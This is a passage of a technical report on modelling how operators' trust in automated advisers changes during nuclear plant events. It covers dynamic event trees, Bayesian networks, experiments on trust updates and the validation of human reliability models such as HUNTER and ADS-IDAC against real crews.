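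An analyst could extend the method to cover mistakes by the adviser, but would still need the probability of each history. In a real event, unlike in the three-recommendation example, that probability depends on the operator and the plant. Sandia National Laboratories' *Dynamic Event Tree Branching* lists the lack of explicit timing as a limitation of conventional event trees.

### How the branches multiply

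The four possible outcomes of a recommendation become eight if the operator may or may not learn the result. This raises the number of possible histories before the fourth recommendation from 64 to 512, and ten recommendations have more than a billion possible histories.

With the Beta model, most of these histories share a trust state with others, because trust depends only on the numbers of known successes and failures. There are 10 possible pairs of counts before the fourth recommendation and 66 after the tenth. An analyst could list these on a worksheet, so trust alone is manageable. The tree becomes unmanageable when it also tracks the plant, because two operators with the same trust may have different water levels and amounts of time left. Merging histories also becomes harder if the update rule gives more weight to recent mistakes.

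Acosta and Siu (1993), in *Dynamic event trees in accident sequence analysis*, faced this problem when they simulated a broken steam generator tube. Their tree tracked the crew's diagnosis and planned actions along with the state of the equipment, and it could branch every 30 seconds. The model had 128 possible equipment states, 324 planning states and 2,304 diagnosis states, so each state could in principle lead to about 96 million others at every step. They reduced this to roughly 200 scenarios by assuming that crews mostly followed procedures and that most instruments worked, and by dropping improbable scenarios.

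Acosta and Siu also merged similar scenarios, but only if the equipment and crew states were identical, the pressures were within 5 psi, and the temperatures were within 5°F. A model with trust would need a similar tolerance, for example merging scenarios only if their trust values differ by less than 0.05. Acosta and Siu observe that if analysts merge scenarios on equipment states alone, the dynamic tree becomes much like a conventional one. The model would then treat two operators with the same pumps running as identical, even if one had just caught the adviser in a mistake. In Acosta and Siu's own results, some scenarios with identical equipment states ended differently, and merging on those states alone would hide such differences.

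Tracking the crew's state did not by itself show that the estimates were more accurate. Acosta and Siu estimated a probability of 0.0043 that the damaged steam generator would overfill after the tube broke. Two conventional studies gave 0.05 and 0.00016, the latter after allowing for recovery. The studies covered different parts of the accident, and Acosta and Siu set many of the crew's branch probabilities by judgement, counting "unlikely" as 0.3 and "very unlikely" as 0.1. An analyst who added trust to such a tree would have to make more judgements of this kind.

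### Dynamic Bayesian networks

A dynamic Bayesian network is a middle option between a worksheet and a full simulation. A Bayesian network is a diagram of factors, called nodes, with arrows from each node to the nodes it influences. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes pointing to it. A dynamic network repeats the diagram at successive times, called time slices, and adds arrows from one slice to the next.

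These networks usually assume that the tables stay the same in every slice and that the next state depends only on the present one. The network can therefore keep one probability for each state instead of a branch for each history.

The three-recommendation example fits into a small network in which trust is either high or low. High-trust operators follow 90% of recommendations, and low-trust operators follow 40%. At the start, 80% of operators have high trust, so the overall chance of following is again 0.8. After a known mistake, half of the high-trust operators move to low trust. After good advice, a tenth of the low-trust operators move to high trust.

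If the mistake comes first, the share with high trust falls from 80% to 40% and then rises to 46%. The expected number of wrong responses is 0.80 + 0.40 + 0.37 = 1.57. If the mistake comes last, the expected number is 1.21. With five invented parameters, the network gives results close to the Beta model's 1.63 and 1.22. The analyst can calculate these results in a spreadsheet, and each further recommendation adds one slice without multiplying the branches.

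The network also gives the probability of joint failures. The chance that an operator follows the wrong first recommendation and then rejects the right second one is 0.30, slightly below the 0.32 from multiplying the separate probabilities. The operators who follow the wrong advice are mostly those with high trust, and half of them still have it afterwards. The covariance between the two failures is slightly negative here, but it was positive in the earlier example, where operators learned the truth only by following the advice. The analyst therefore cannot assume that dependence between failures always makes joint failures more likely.

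### Networks in human reliability analysis

Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, use networks to explain why one failure affects the next. They distinguish three types of dependence:

- **Sequential:** the event tree determines whether the crew reaches the second task at all.
- **Static causal:** both tasks share a condition, such as a confusing procedure, and failure at the first task is evidence that the condition is bad.
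- **Dynamic causal:** failure at the first task changes the conditions for the second, for example by raising stress.

Trust can cause both static and dynamic dependence between events. In the static case, an operator who rejects good advice may always have distrusted machines, and the rejection is evidence of this. In the dynamic case, an operator may have trusted the automated adviser until it made a mistake. Only the second operator's trust has changed, but both are more likely to reject the next recommendation.

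Cheng and colleagues apply the method to a station blackout, in which three operators go to the main steam relief valves and open them by hand. The operators must follow the right procedure and then operate the right valve. Stress and team effectiveness influence both tasks. The researchers used a questionnaire to estimate the probability of high stress at 0.333 and of poor team effectiveness at 0.438.

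They then suppose that the crew communicates correctly while following the procedure, which is evidence that conditions are good. In their calculation, the probability of high stress falls to 0.323 and the probability of poor team effectiveness falls to 0.430. The HEP for operating the wrong component falls by about 2%, from 0.0004566 to 0.0004468.

The calculation contains a small error because it divides by 1, whereas Bayes' theorem requires dividing by the probability of correct communication, which is 0.987 in the paper's table. The correct probabilities are 0.327 for high stress and 0.436 for poor team effectiveness, and using them would lower the HEP by less than 2%.

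The effect is small because correct communication was almost certain anyway, so observing it adds little information. With the same table, a communication failure would raise the probability of high stress to 0.79 and of poor team effectiveness to 0.60. Similarly, in a network with a trust node, the analyst would learn far more from one rejection by an operator who nearly always follows advice than from another acceptance.

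The case study covers only static causal dependence. Cheng and colleagues give equations for the dynamic type, which a model of changing trust would need, but leave demonstrating it to a separate paper. Their network has no trust node. In the case study, as in THERP's formulas, success at one task makes failure at the next less likely, which may not hold for advice.

### A network that changes over time

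Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, built a network that runs over time to estimate situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening in the plant and what will happen next. They identified 11 performance shaping factors from 212 reports of events at Chinese nuclear plants. Factors such as training, procedures and automation level stay fixed during an event, while stress and attention change from one time slice to the next.

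The researchers set those changes using recordings of 41 people, 33 of them licensed operators, in a simulated steam generator tube rupture lasting about 25 minutes. They inferred stress from the skin's electrical activity and attention from pupil size. Over ten time slices, the probability of adequate situation awareness fell from 0.778 to 0.762.

The network's estimates agreed well with operators' scores on a questionnaire that tested their knowledge of the plant. At the four points compared, the estimates were about 2% below the scores, which fell from 0.791 to 0.778. But a constant value of 0.784 would have been within 1% of all four scores, so the comparison can't show that modelling change improved the estimates. Chen and colleagues also used the same experiment to set the network's parameters and to check its results. A better test for a trust network would use an event that changes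 trust sharply, such as an adviser's first serious mistake.

In this network, an automated adviser would presumably come under the automation level factor, which stays fixed, so a mistake by the adviser could not change how the operator responds to the adviser. A modeller could add trust as a third changing factor. Skin and pupil measurements would be a poor guide to trust, because a falling water level could raise stress whether or not the operator trusted the adviser. The transition probabilities for trust would have to come from experiments that record each recommendation, what the operator learned about it and what the operator did next.

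*Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) raises the further objection that dynamic Bayesian networks have no mathematical account of how trust stabilises as a person works repeatedly with the same robot. The two-level network above has this weakness, because half of the high-trust operators lose their trust after a mistake, whether it is the adviser's first recommendation or its hundredth. A modeller can correct this by storing the two Beta counts in the node instead of a trust level, but this makes the table larger.

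The plant is harder to represent in a network, because water levels and temperatures change continuously and an analyst would have to divide them into coarse categories. As a practical compromise, the analyst could run the plant simulator for a few typical responses to each recommendation and estimate how often the operator would see the result before the next decision. The analyst could then put those probabilities into the network and use the full loop only for events in which small differences in timing change what the operator learns.

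## How quickly trust changes in practice

The case for simulating trust depends on an operator's trust changing enough during one event to alter later decisions. Trust can also change from one shift to the next, and over months in which the adviser is nearly always right. The operator gets different feedback on each time scale, so a model may need to update trust continuously to represent changes on one scale, but set it only at the start of the event to represent changes on another.

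### Minutes: small steps after each result

For *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle showed 75 adults, with an average age of 23, 150 pictures for two seconds each. In each of 40 trials, participants then had to pick which of two pictures they had seen. They made a first choice, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and made a final choice. After learning whether the final choice was correct, which also revealed whether the aid had been right, they rated their trust in it from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The 40 trials took about nine minutes in the laboratory.

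| First choice | Advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

One wrong recommendation lowered trust about as much as two to four right ones raised it. The aid's reliability did not significantly affect the size of these changes. But a less reliable aid made more mistakes, so trust after the last trial averaged 57, 74 and 82 in the three groups, ordered from least to most reliable aid.

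Participants gave the aid more credit when they needed its help. Among those who finished with the right answer, good advice raised trust by 1.9 points if their first choice had been wrong and by 1.2 if it had been right. The pattern was weaker for bad advice. Participants who finished with the wrong answer lost 5.0 points of trust if their first choice had been right and 4.2 if it had been wrong, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

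The drop in trust after a mistake also depended on the outcome. Participants who gave up a right answer to follow the aid lost 5.0 points, while those who kept their right answer lost 3.7. In the leak, an operator who rejects the third recommendation and keeps the water flowing may therefore lose less trust in the adviser than one who cuts back the injection. An update rule with a single weight for failures would give both operators the same loss.

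All these steps are small. If an operator's trust is 70 when the leak starts, it would rise to about 73 after two good recommendations and drop to 68 after the bad one. The chance of following the next recommendation would fall from 76% to 71% on Gao and Lee's curve, with self-confidence at 0.60. An analyst could reasonably ignore that change, although individuals varied widely. The average loss was 5.0 points with a standard deviation of 4.6, so some people lost about ten points and others almost none.

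### Larger drops after a dangerous failure

A frightening mistake can reduce trust far more than a harmless one, such as forgetting a picture. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself while they watched videos. Each person completed three drives of about 15 minutes and rated their trust from 1 to 7 eight times per drive. In the third drive, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, early in the drive for half the drivers and late for the others.

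Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 20 drivers in each group, a true difference of ten percentage points could easily have gone undetected. In the early-failure group, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it recovered fully during the remaining ten minutes or so of the drive.

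If the operator in the leak lost a third of their trust, it would fall from 0.73 to 0.49, and their chance of following the fourth recommendation would fall from 76% to 47%. An analyst who used the picture task to set the weight of a failure would predict a drop of only 5 percentage points in that chance. The severity of the mistake therefore matters more here than the choice between update equations.

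The quick recovery of trust may not carry over to automated advice. Ten minutes of smooth driving gives the driver continuous evidence that the car is working again, whereas an automated adviser might make only one recommendation in that time. Drivers could also see each swerve, while a control-room operator has to infer the adviser's mistakes from instruments.

Drivers watched the road more after the failure, then went back to their videos while their trust was still recovering. Ebinger and colleagues could not tell whether attention returns to its earlier level faster than trust does, or whether their data were too coarse to show a slower change. If attention does return faster, a simulation that derives checking directly from trust would keep the operator checking for too long.

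Trust also changed when nothing failed outright. In an earlier drive with heavy rain, poor visibility and money apparently at stake, average trust was 3.8, compared with 5.7 in good weather. Drivers took control 3.3 times, compared with 1.3 in good weather. The car also drifted slightly within its lane in the rain, so drivers may have lost some trust because of the drifting rather than the danger. Even so, a model that updates trust only after right and wrong advice could fail to capture a loss that begins when the alarms start.

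### Language models start with high trust

The experiments by Jones and colleagues measured reliance directly. Their first experiment took place at roughly the pace of a plant event, with five conversations that lasted just over a minute each on average. The students saw the correct answer after every conversation. The following figures show how often a language model won them over when it disagreed with them:

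| Language model's record | First conversation | Fourth conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% |

Three known mistakes in a row cut reliance by more than a third. However, the language model had instructions to argue for wrong answers, and no plant would keep an adviser that failed so often. One mistake by a normally dependable adviser could have a smaller effect, or a larger one because nobody expects it.

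Good advice had a less certain effect. In the fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, the language model persuaded people 83% of the time in the first conversation and 90% after four correct ones, but the rise was not significant. The increase was larger, from 74% to 90%, in a comparison that allowed for the mix of true and false claims. Jones and colleagues conclude that people tend to start with high trust in a language model and lose it, rather than gain it gradually.

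This weakens part of the argument for simulating trust. In the leak, two good recommendations might make the operator only slightly more likely to follow the bad third one. Over-reliance at that point would depend mostly on how much the operator trusted the system before the event, which an analyst can put on a worksheet. Changes in trust would matter more for the fourth recommendation, after the operator has discovered the mistake.

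The language model's record affected persuasion only when people received feedback. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, students still judged that the always-wrong model was wrong more often than the perfect one (4.0 out of 7, compared with 3.0), but this did not make them harder to persuade.

During an event, operators get feedback from water levels, alarms and other instruments. A model needs to treat trust as a changing state only if that feedback could reveal a serious mistake by the adviser while operators still have decisions to make about its recommendations.

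### When reliability changes gradually

An adviser can also get worse gradually, for example as instruments fail one after another. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) describes an experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues in which an aid's reliability changed over 300 trials. It rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Trust declined in both groups, even though the first group's aid became perfect. Participants received no feedback on their accuracy.

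Holland and colleagues used a similar design with 80 online workers, who judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares when the split was always 51 to 49. The workers again received no feedback, and this time trust stayed about level in both groups. But workers with the improving aid became more likely to switch to its answer, and those with the deteriorating aid became less likely. These trends differed significantly from each other, although neither was significant alone. The workers may have judged each recommendation against their own impression of the image, which would let them resist some bad advice without changing their opinion of the aid.

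Feedback did not make trust follow reliability either. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, told another 80 online workers the right answer after every trial. Those who started with a reliable aid trusted their aid more throughout than the others did, even when it had become no more accurate than a coin toss.

This result is hard to reconcile with either of the update rules compared earlier. By the end, each group had seen 225 right recommendations and 75 wrong ones, so the Beta model would predict the same final trust for two people with the same starting values. The experience model would predict higher trust in the aid that finished with a perfect block, but in the experiment the other aid kept the higher trust.

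The way the researchers measured trust may explain why it changed in the picture task but not here. Participants in the picture task rated the aid immediately after each result, and asking about trust right after a mistake may prompt a lower rating. Holland and Neyedli asked only once every ten trials. Reliability also changed by just 10 percentage points every 50 trials, a difference of one mistake in ten, which is easy to overlook.

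The analyst might therefore do better to keep trust at its starting level when an adviser deteriorates gradually, because a model that lowered trust promptly would make the virtual operator more alert to the decline than these workers were.

### From one session to the next

Correa-Jullian and colleagues measured trust before, during and after a driving simulator appointment of about 90 minutes. They recruited 72 volunteers and, after removing invalid runs, analysed data from 50 of them, aged 19 to 39. Each person completed four scenarios of about five minutes each. In every scenario, the automated car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely, and the driver had to notice and take control. The car displayed a warning in only two of the four scenarios.

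After each scenario, drivers rated how well they understood the system, how far they agreed with its decision, and how trustworthy they found it. The researchers averaged the three ratings to get a trust PSF on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 4.96 | 4.35 |
| No warning | 3.89 | 3.89 |

The car made the same kind of mistake each time, but in light traffic, failing to give a warning lowered its score by about one point. An adviser that reports its uncertainty might likewise lose less trust over a bad recommendation than one that sounds certain. Part of the one-point difference may reflect understanding rather than trust, since the PSF combines the two and a failure without warning is harder to understand.

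Drivers also answered 12 questions about automated driving in general at the beginning and end of the appointment. The proportion who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74% to 28%, and the proportion who agreed that automation was safer than manual driving fell from 58% to 24%. Experience with one faulty system may therefore lower people's trust in the next. If a plant replaced a poor adviser with a good one, operators could still distrust the new one somewhat.

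Correa-Jullian and colleagues recommend including trust in risk models as a factor that changes with experience. Their results support a change over the whole appointment but provide less evidence of how trust changed during it. Every scenario contained a failure, so drivers had no run of good performance in which to regain trust. The results compare trust by traffic and warning, not by scenario order, so they don't show whether the first failure caused most of the loss. Drivers also attended only one appointment, so the study doesn't show how much of the loss would have lasted until the next day.

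Between shifts, operators can learn things they could not see during an event. A review may show that the adviser was wrong, or a colleague may describe a failure on another shift. The analyst can use the resulting level of trust as the starting condition for the next event, and set it differently for crews that have recently seen the adviser fail and crews that have not.

### Students, drivers and licensed operators

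The participants in the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues were psychology undergraduates, those in the picture task were mostly in their twenties, and those who judged the coloured squares were online workers. The simulator drivers are closer to control-room operators because they supervised a machine that could cause an accident, but those in Ebinger and colleagues' study had little or no experience with automated driving. Apart from Lee and Moray's three-day juice-plant study, these experiments on how trust changes lasted no more than a few hours, and the worst outcome for a participant was a simulated crash or lower pay.

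Licensed operators could respond more or less strongly than these participants. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, reviews evidence that experts are less likely than novices to be misled by automation, but can still be misled. In cockpit simulations that Stein cites, pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, although they had said they would not. Even professionals' predictions of how they would treat the adviser may therefore be a poor basis for setting starting reliance.

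The laboratory results are therefore more useful for choosing the form of a model than for setting its parameters. They support giving failures more weight than successes, and dangerous failures the most. The values of those weights would have to come from data on operators using the adviser on a plant simulator.

### Months of mostly correct advice

Stein focuses mainly on how long use of AI assistance affects people who review nuclear safety documents, but it could affect operators in the same way. If an aid is nearly always right, its users learn that checking rarely finds anything, so they check less. The most serious mistakes may then come after people have stopped looking for them. Their ability to do the work unaided can also fade. Colleagues may not make up for the reduced checking, because each can assume that someone else has checked. In an experiment that Stein cites, teams were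 no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had missed.

An operator who checks less also finds fewer of the adviser's mistakes, so trust can rise even though the adviser has not improved. Suppose an adviser makes 200 recommendations a year and 10 are wrong. An operator who checks them all finds the 10 mistakes and sees that the adviser is right 95% of the time. An operator who checks a fifth of the recommendations finds about two mistakes. If the other eight have no visible consequences, the adviser appears to be right 99% of the time, which seems to justify checking even less.

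Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from AI-assisted nuclear review. Most of the figures in the paper come from studies of medical decisions. In several of them, clinicians who received automated guidance changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. In another, accurate AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. These studies show that professionals sometimes follow bad advice, but don't measure whether this tendency grows over months.

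*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions take place within a single session. It cites one field study, by Kahr and colleagues, in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system more over time even though they recognised its flaws. This fits Stein's concern, but the greater trust could also be justified if the flaws were minor or easy to work around.

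Surveys of AI users suggest the same conclusion, with similar uncertainty. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a three-wave survey in which ratings of AI's reliability rose over time. AI systems were also improving, so the higher ratings may have been accurate. Ratings of data safety fell from 5.5 to 4.9 between the second and third waves, so a single trust score would have hidden two opposite trends.

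Known mistakes do not necessarily reverse the rise in trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users of language models how false statements had affected their trust. About half (49%) reported no change, 20% a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. These are users' recollections, and some of those who reported a significant loss probably lost trust only when the survey showed them an example. Others described a gradual decline. An analyst who gave every operator the same long-run trend would miss this variation.

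When trust changes over months, it belongs in the model's starting conditions, and IDAC's exclusion of learning is reasonable. The starting value still needs regular revision, particularly if the adviser learns and changes, as Skogstad and colleagues warn.

The analyst should revise the rate of checking along with trust. In the earlier hypothetical example, operators who checked 20% of recommendations followed almost twice as many wrong ones as those who checked 70%. If a crew's checking rate fell from 70% to 20% during its first year with the adviser, an error probability measured when the plant introduced the system would be only about half the true one by the end of that year.

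Stein recommends tracking how often reviewers accept or change AI output and inserting deliberate errors to see whether they notice. A plant could adapt this by including a few wrong recommendations in simulator training after operators have used the adviser for one month, six months and two years. The proportion of wrong recommendations that crews follow would give the analyst a starting level of over-reliance for each stage, without a questionnaire about trust.

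## How well the models predict real operators

The last premise in the argument for simulating trust is that analysts can estimate the extra parameters well enough to predict reliance better. Researchers have compared HUNTER, ADS-IDAC and several worksheet methods with real operators. These comparisons did not involve an automated adviser, but they are relevant because an analyst would have to add the trust state to one of these models.

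### HUNTER against people

Lew, Boring and Ulrich (2023), in *Human Error and Performance Modeling With Virtual Operator Model (HUNTER)*, ran HUNTER 500 times on each of two tasks in the Rancor simulator. In the first, the plant is at full power when both feedwater pumps stop and will not restart, so the operator has to shut the plant down quickly. In the second, which is longer and harder, the operator starts the plant from cold and brings it to full power. Chosun University in Korea had already collected data from people doing the same tasks.

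| | HUNTER | Students | Licensed operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, loss of feedwater | 5 min 2 s (500 runs) | 3 min 15 s (10 people) | 2 min 34 s (4 people) |
| Average time, startup | 12 min 13 s (404 completed runs) | 9 min 40 s (19 people) | 12 min 6 s (9 people) |
| Error rate | 0.0012 for actions, 0.0008 for checks | 0.009 for tasks | 0.006 for tasks |

HUNTER completed the shutdown in every run, but its average of 302 seconds was almost twice the licensed operators' time. Its virtual operator did not speed up the way real operators do in an emergency.

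The startup times look much closer, with only seven seconds between HUNTER's time and the licensed operators' average. But the nine operators' times had a standard deviation of nearly seven minutes, so their average could easily be several minutes off, and the close match is partly luck.

HUNTER reached full power in only 404 of the 500 startups. People raised the power by adjusting the controls without going back to the procedure each time, whereas the virtual operator worked from written steps and reacted too slowly. An analyst who used the 96 failed runs to calculate a human error probability of 0.19 would mostly be measuring a limitation of the software.

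The virtual operator made 10 errors in 8,078 actions and 20 in 23,824 checks. The GOMS-HRA values from 2016 give both activities a nominal HEP of 0.001, which would produce about 8 and 24 errors. The simulation therefore seems to have roughly reproduced the error rates its developers put in. The human rates were 5 to 11 times higher, although one task in the human data may contain several actions and checks. Lew and colleagues accept that HUNTER's HEPs need more work before they represent people.

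The results for version 3.0 are further from human performance. Boring and colleagues ran the startup 500 times in each of eight conditions, and the completion rate ranged from 6% to 89%. A virtual novice finished about 6% of startups without time pressure and about 50% with it, because time pressure made the novice work faster. Boring and colleagues say that these rates probably don't reflect actual performance and that they have no human data for the same conditions.

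Other data are available from the same research group, which has recorded 36 students and 36 professional operators on Rancor and a second simplified simulator. Using Rancor data from 20 students and 20 professionals, the researchers tested whether any of 13 statistical distributions described how long five basic activities take. In one emergency procedure, several distributions fitted the times for operating a control and setting a value, but none fitted the times for checking an indicator or obtaining information. For decisions made with a procedure, a few fitted the students' times but none fitted the professionals' times. *An Investigation of Time Distributions for Task Primitives* reports that fits were more common in abnormal and emergency procedures than in routine ones. An analyst could draw times directly from the recordings instead of fitting a distribution, but would still need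 recordings of people deciding whether to take advice.

In *Virtual Human in the Loop (VHITL)*, Boring, Ulrich and colleagues propose using HUNTER to generate synthetic data, for example to screen new control-room technology before people try it. According to the HUNTER guide, such runs can produce a thousand times as much data as a study with human participants. More runs reduce random error but can't correct a wrong assumption. For example, 500,000 runs of the feedwater task would give a very precise estimate of HUNTER's average time of 302 seconds, but that average would still be about twice the time licensed operators take.

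Ulrich and colleagues, from the same group, say that virtual operators need more data before they will generalise to new situations. Rancor can help collect this data because its digital procedures record each step a person takes, and the software can often detect whether the step succeeded. If an adviser were added, the same log could record whether the person followed or rejected each recommendation.

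### Blind predictions from ADS-IDAC

Coyne gave ADS-IDAC a harder test by submitting predictions before seeing what the crews did. Fourteen licensed crews at the Halden research simulator in Norway faced a loss of all feedwater to the steam generators, which normally remove heat from the reactor. They eventually had to use "feed and bleed" cooling, injecting cold water into the reactor system and letting hot water out through relief valves.

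The procedure calls for feed and bleed when the level in two steam generators falls below 12%. In the harder version of the scenario, two of the three level indicators were stuck above 12%, so the crew never saw that cue. Of all these tests, this version came closest to the misleading instrument in the leak.

Coyne correctly predicted that some crews would shut the reactor down by hand before the automatic system did, some would fail to block automatic signals that would interfere with recovery, and some would not open the relief path properly. Coyne also correctly predicted that some crews would be late in stopping the reactor coolant pumps, but expected them to skip the step, whereas they had started the procedure late.

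Coyne's model was poor at predicting when crews would start the emergency procedure, because the assumed delays were too short and varied too little from crew to crew. The assumed distribution implies an average delay of about three minutes, on top of a fixed minimum, while the distributions Coyne later fitted to the crews imply between six and a half and just over eight minutes.

Another timing error came from the plant model rather than the crew model. The steam generator level in Coyne's plant model reached 12% about ten minutes earlier than in the Halden simulator, largely because the two level gauges were calibrated differently. As a result, the virtual crew acted much too early even though it followed the same rule as a real crew. If the virtual operator had a trust state, an error like this could expose the adviser's mistake before the next recommendation instead of after it, and the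 operator would lose trust at the wrong moment.

Real crews also made choices the model did not contain. When the pressure was low enough to pump water back into the steam generators, the virtual crew did so, but none of the Halden crews did. Coyne suggests they did not want to send cold water into a hot steam generator while feed and bleed was already cooling the reactor.

Coyne then corrected the plant model and refitted the crew model to the recordings. Seven branching rules were enough to reproduce the range of behaviour in the easier scenario, and ten in the harder one. Running every combination for the easier scenario could have taken more than 30 days on one computer, so Coyne ran selected combinations that matched the crews. Coyne acknowledges that reproducing known behaviour does not validate the model's predictions.

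In the blind test, ADS-IDAC helped Coyne identify several ways crews would differ, but it did not predict when they would act. This result supports a narrower claim than the dissertation's conclusion, which is that ADS-IDAC can assess human error more realistically than static methods because it calculates what each action does to the plant.

### Worksheets against the same crews

Thirteen teams of analysts also predicted, mostly with worksheet methods, how the Halden crews would perform. The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes the protocol, which was stricter than the one for HUNTER. The assessors reviewed the teams' predictions before seeing any crew results, and the Halden staff analysed the crews without seeing the predictions.

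The teams' HEPs for the same failure varied widely, even though they all had the same detailed description of it. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports a spread of "close to three digits" between calculated and experimental results, which apparently means a factor of nearly 1,000. Some teams gave low HEPs to the hardest tasks, and many ranked the tasks in the wrong order. No method consistently overestimated HEPs, so an analyst can't count on any of them for a conservative estimate.

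All 14 crews found and isolated the damaged steam generator when a tube broke, but 7 of them failed when the radiation readings that normally reveal the break were also missing. The NRC found that analysts predicting crew performance often treated diagnosis as a single step at the start, and so missed the thinking that crews do while they work through a procedure.

Simulations can be similarly optimistic. For a similar accident with failed radiation readings, Diaconeasa and Mosleh's ADS-IDAC model assigned an 87.82% probability to the main successful path. The simulated accident also included a broken steam line, and the plant and time limits may have differed, so the Halden result is only a rough check on the model's prediction.

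The loss-of-feedwater scenarios also tested the usual treatment of dependence. Every crew that failed to start feed and bleed before the steam generators dried out later started it before the core was damaged. Most analysis teams had used THERP's dependence formulas, which overestimated the chance of a second failure. The NRC concludes that analysts should pay more attention to how the plant and the crew's information change, and less to whether the same people are working in the same place. That favours simulation in principle. But although new information helped these crews recover, learning that an adviser was wrong might lead an operator to reject its next good recommendation.

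*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) repeated the exercise with four crews at an American plant. This time nine teams used four methods, with at least two teams on each, and the analysts could visit the plant and interview its trainers. The HEPs were less scattered and mostly followed the order of difficulty. The two teams using SPAR-H agreed less closely than the two using ASEP, a simplified relative of THERP. Teams with similar HEPs sometimes gave quite different reasons for them. Some analysts had also taken part in the Halden study and may have learned from it.

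Both studies provide much more information about hard tasks than easy ones. If all four crews succeed at a task, the failure probability could be as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level. With 14 successes out of 14, the limit is 19%. Neither sample is large enough to distinguish an HEP of 0.01 from one of 0.001.

Coyne, using ADS-IDAC, and the worksheet teams made predictions about the same crews, but the NRC's assessments of individual methods do not include ADS-IDAC. The worksheet teams had to state human error probabilities, which the assessors could mark as too low or ranked in the wrong order, while Coyne mainly predicted actions and their timing. The results therefore don't show which approach is more accurate, even for ordinary control-room tasks.

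### Trust in people the model has not seen

For a PRA, a trust model has to predict how operators outside the original experiment will respond to advice. A close fit, such as Gao and Lee's, is weak evidence that a model can do this when the same data helped set its parameters. Predicting a person's later ratings from their earlier ones is also a fairly easy test, because the first few ratings show whether the person is inclined to trust the machine.

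Chung and Yang's three types of people show roughly how much harder it is to predict a stranger. If an analyst predicted the average long-run trust of 0.55 for everyone, the prediction would be wrong by 0.19 on average, even if each person matched their type exactly. That error is larger than the 0.12 drop in trust after one known mistake in the earlier comparison of update rules. An analyst might therefore gain more from finding out where an operator's trust starts than from improving the equation that updates it.

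Two NRC experiments gave similar results. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues had participants work through emergency procedures as part of a simulated three-person crew. They compared automation that waits for the operator's consent with automation that acts unless the operator objects. Overall, trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two types. However, participants' general trust in automation, measured beforehand, predicted how they used the automation and what they thought of it. The experiments varied the level of automation and the workload but not the order of an adviser's mistakes, so they do not test a model's rule for updating trust.

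A model fitted to one task may also predict poorly on another. A failure weight that fits the small losses of trust in the picture-memory task would be badly wrong for drivers whose car swerved out of its lane.

### Different parameters, same behaviour

Modellers cannot estimate some trust parameters from reliance alone, however many operators take part. The Beta model has two starting totals and two weights, and multiplying all four by ten does not change the predicted trust. If operators follow advice with a probability equal to their trust, modellers can estimate only the ratios between the parameters from those choices. Trust ratings can supply the missing information if the modeller assumes that the scatter in the ratings also follows the Beta distribution. Otherwise the modeller has to set one of the four values in advance.

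The link from trust to reliance has a similar problem. If the chance of following advice is an S-shaped function of *k*(*T* − *S*), where *T* is trust, *S* is self-confidence and *k* sets how strongly the operator acts on the difference, then halving every value of *T* − *S* and doubling *k* leaves the predicted choices unchanged. An operator whose trust varies widely but who reacts weakly to it can therefore make the same choices as one whose trust hardly changes but who reacts strongly.

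This matters only when the model also uses trust to predict something besides whether the operator follows the advice, such as how often the operator checks a second instrument. The two versions would then produce different predictions.

Even when a parameter can be estimated in principle, a study may have too little data to estimate it precisely. In the Beta model from the earlier comparison, a failure has a weight of 1.6, and trust is 0.58 after two good recommendations and one bad one. If 40 crews go through that history and 58% of them follow the next recommendation, the 95% confidence interval for that percentage runs from about 43% to 73%. Even with the other three parameters known exactly, that interval is consistent with any failure weight from zero to nearly 5.

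Later in the event, after four more correct recommendations, trust would be 0.81 with a weight of zero and 0.57 with a weight of 5. Both weights are consistent with what the 40 crews did, but a weight of zero describes operators who took no notice of the mistake, while a weight of 5 describes operators whose trust has still not recovered from it.

### Few operators, rare errors and changing advisers

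The number of crews an experiment needs depends on how much a mistake changes reliance. In the earlier example based on the swerving car, a dangerous mistake cuts the chance of following the next recommendation from 76% to 47%. An experiment would need about 43 crews in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the chance falls only to 71%, as in the example based on the picture task, the experiment would need about 1,220 crews in each group. Even forty crews is a lot to ask for, given that the Halden study had 14 and the American study had four.

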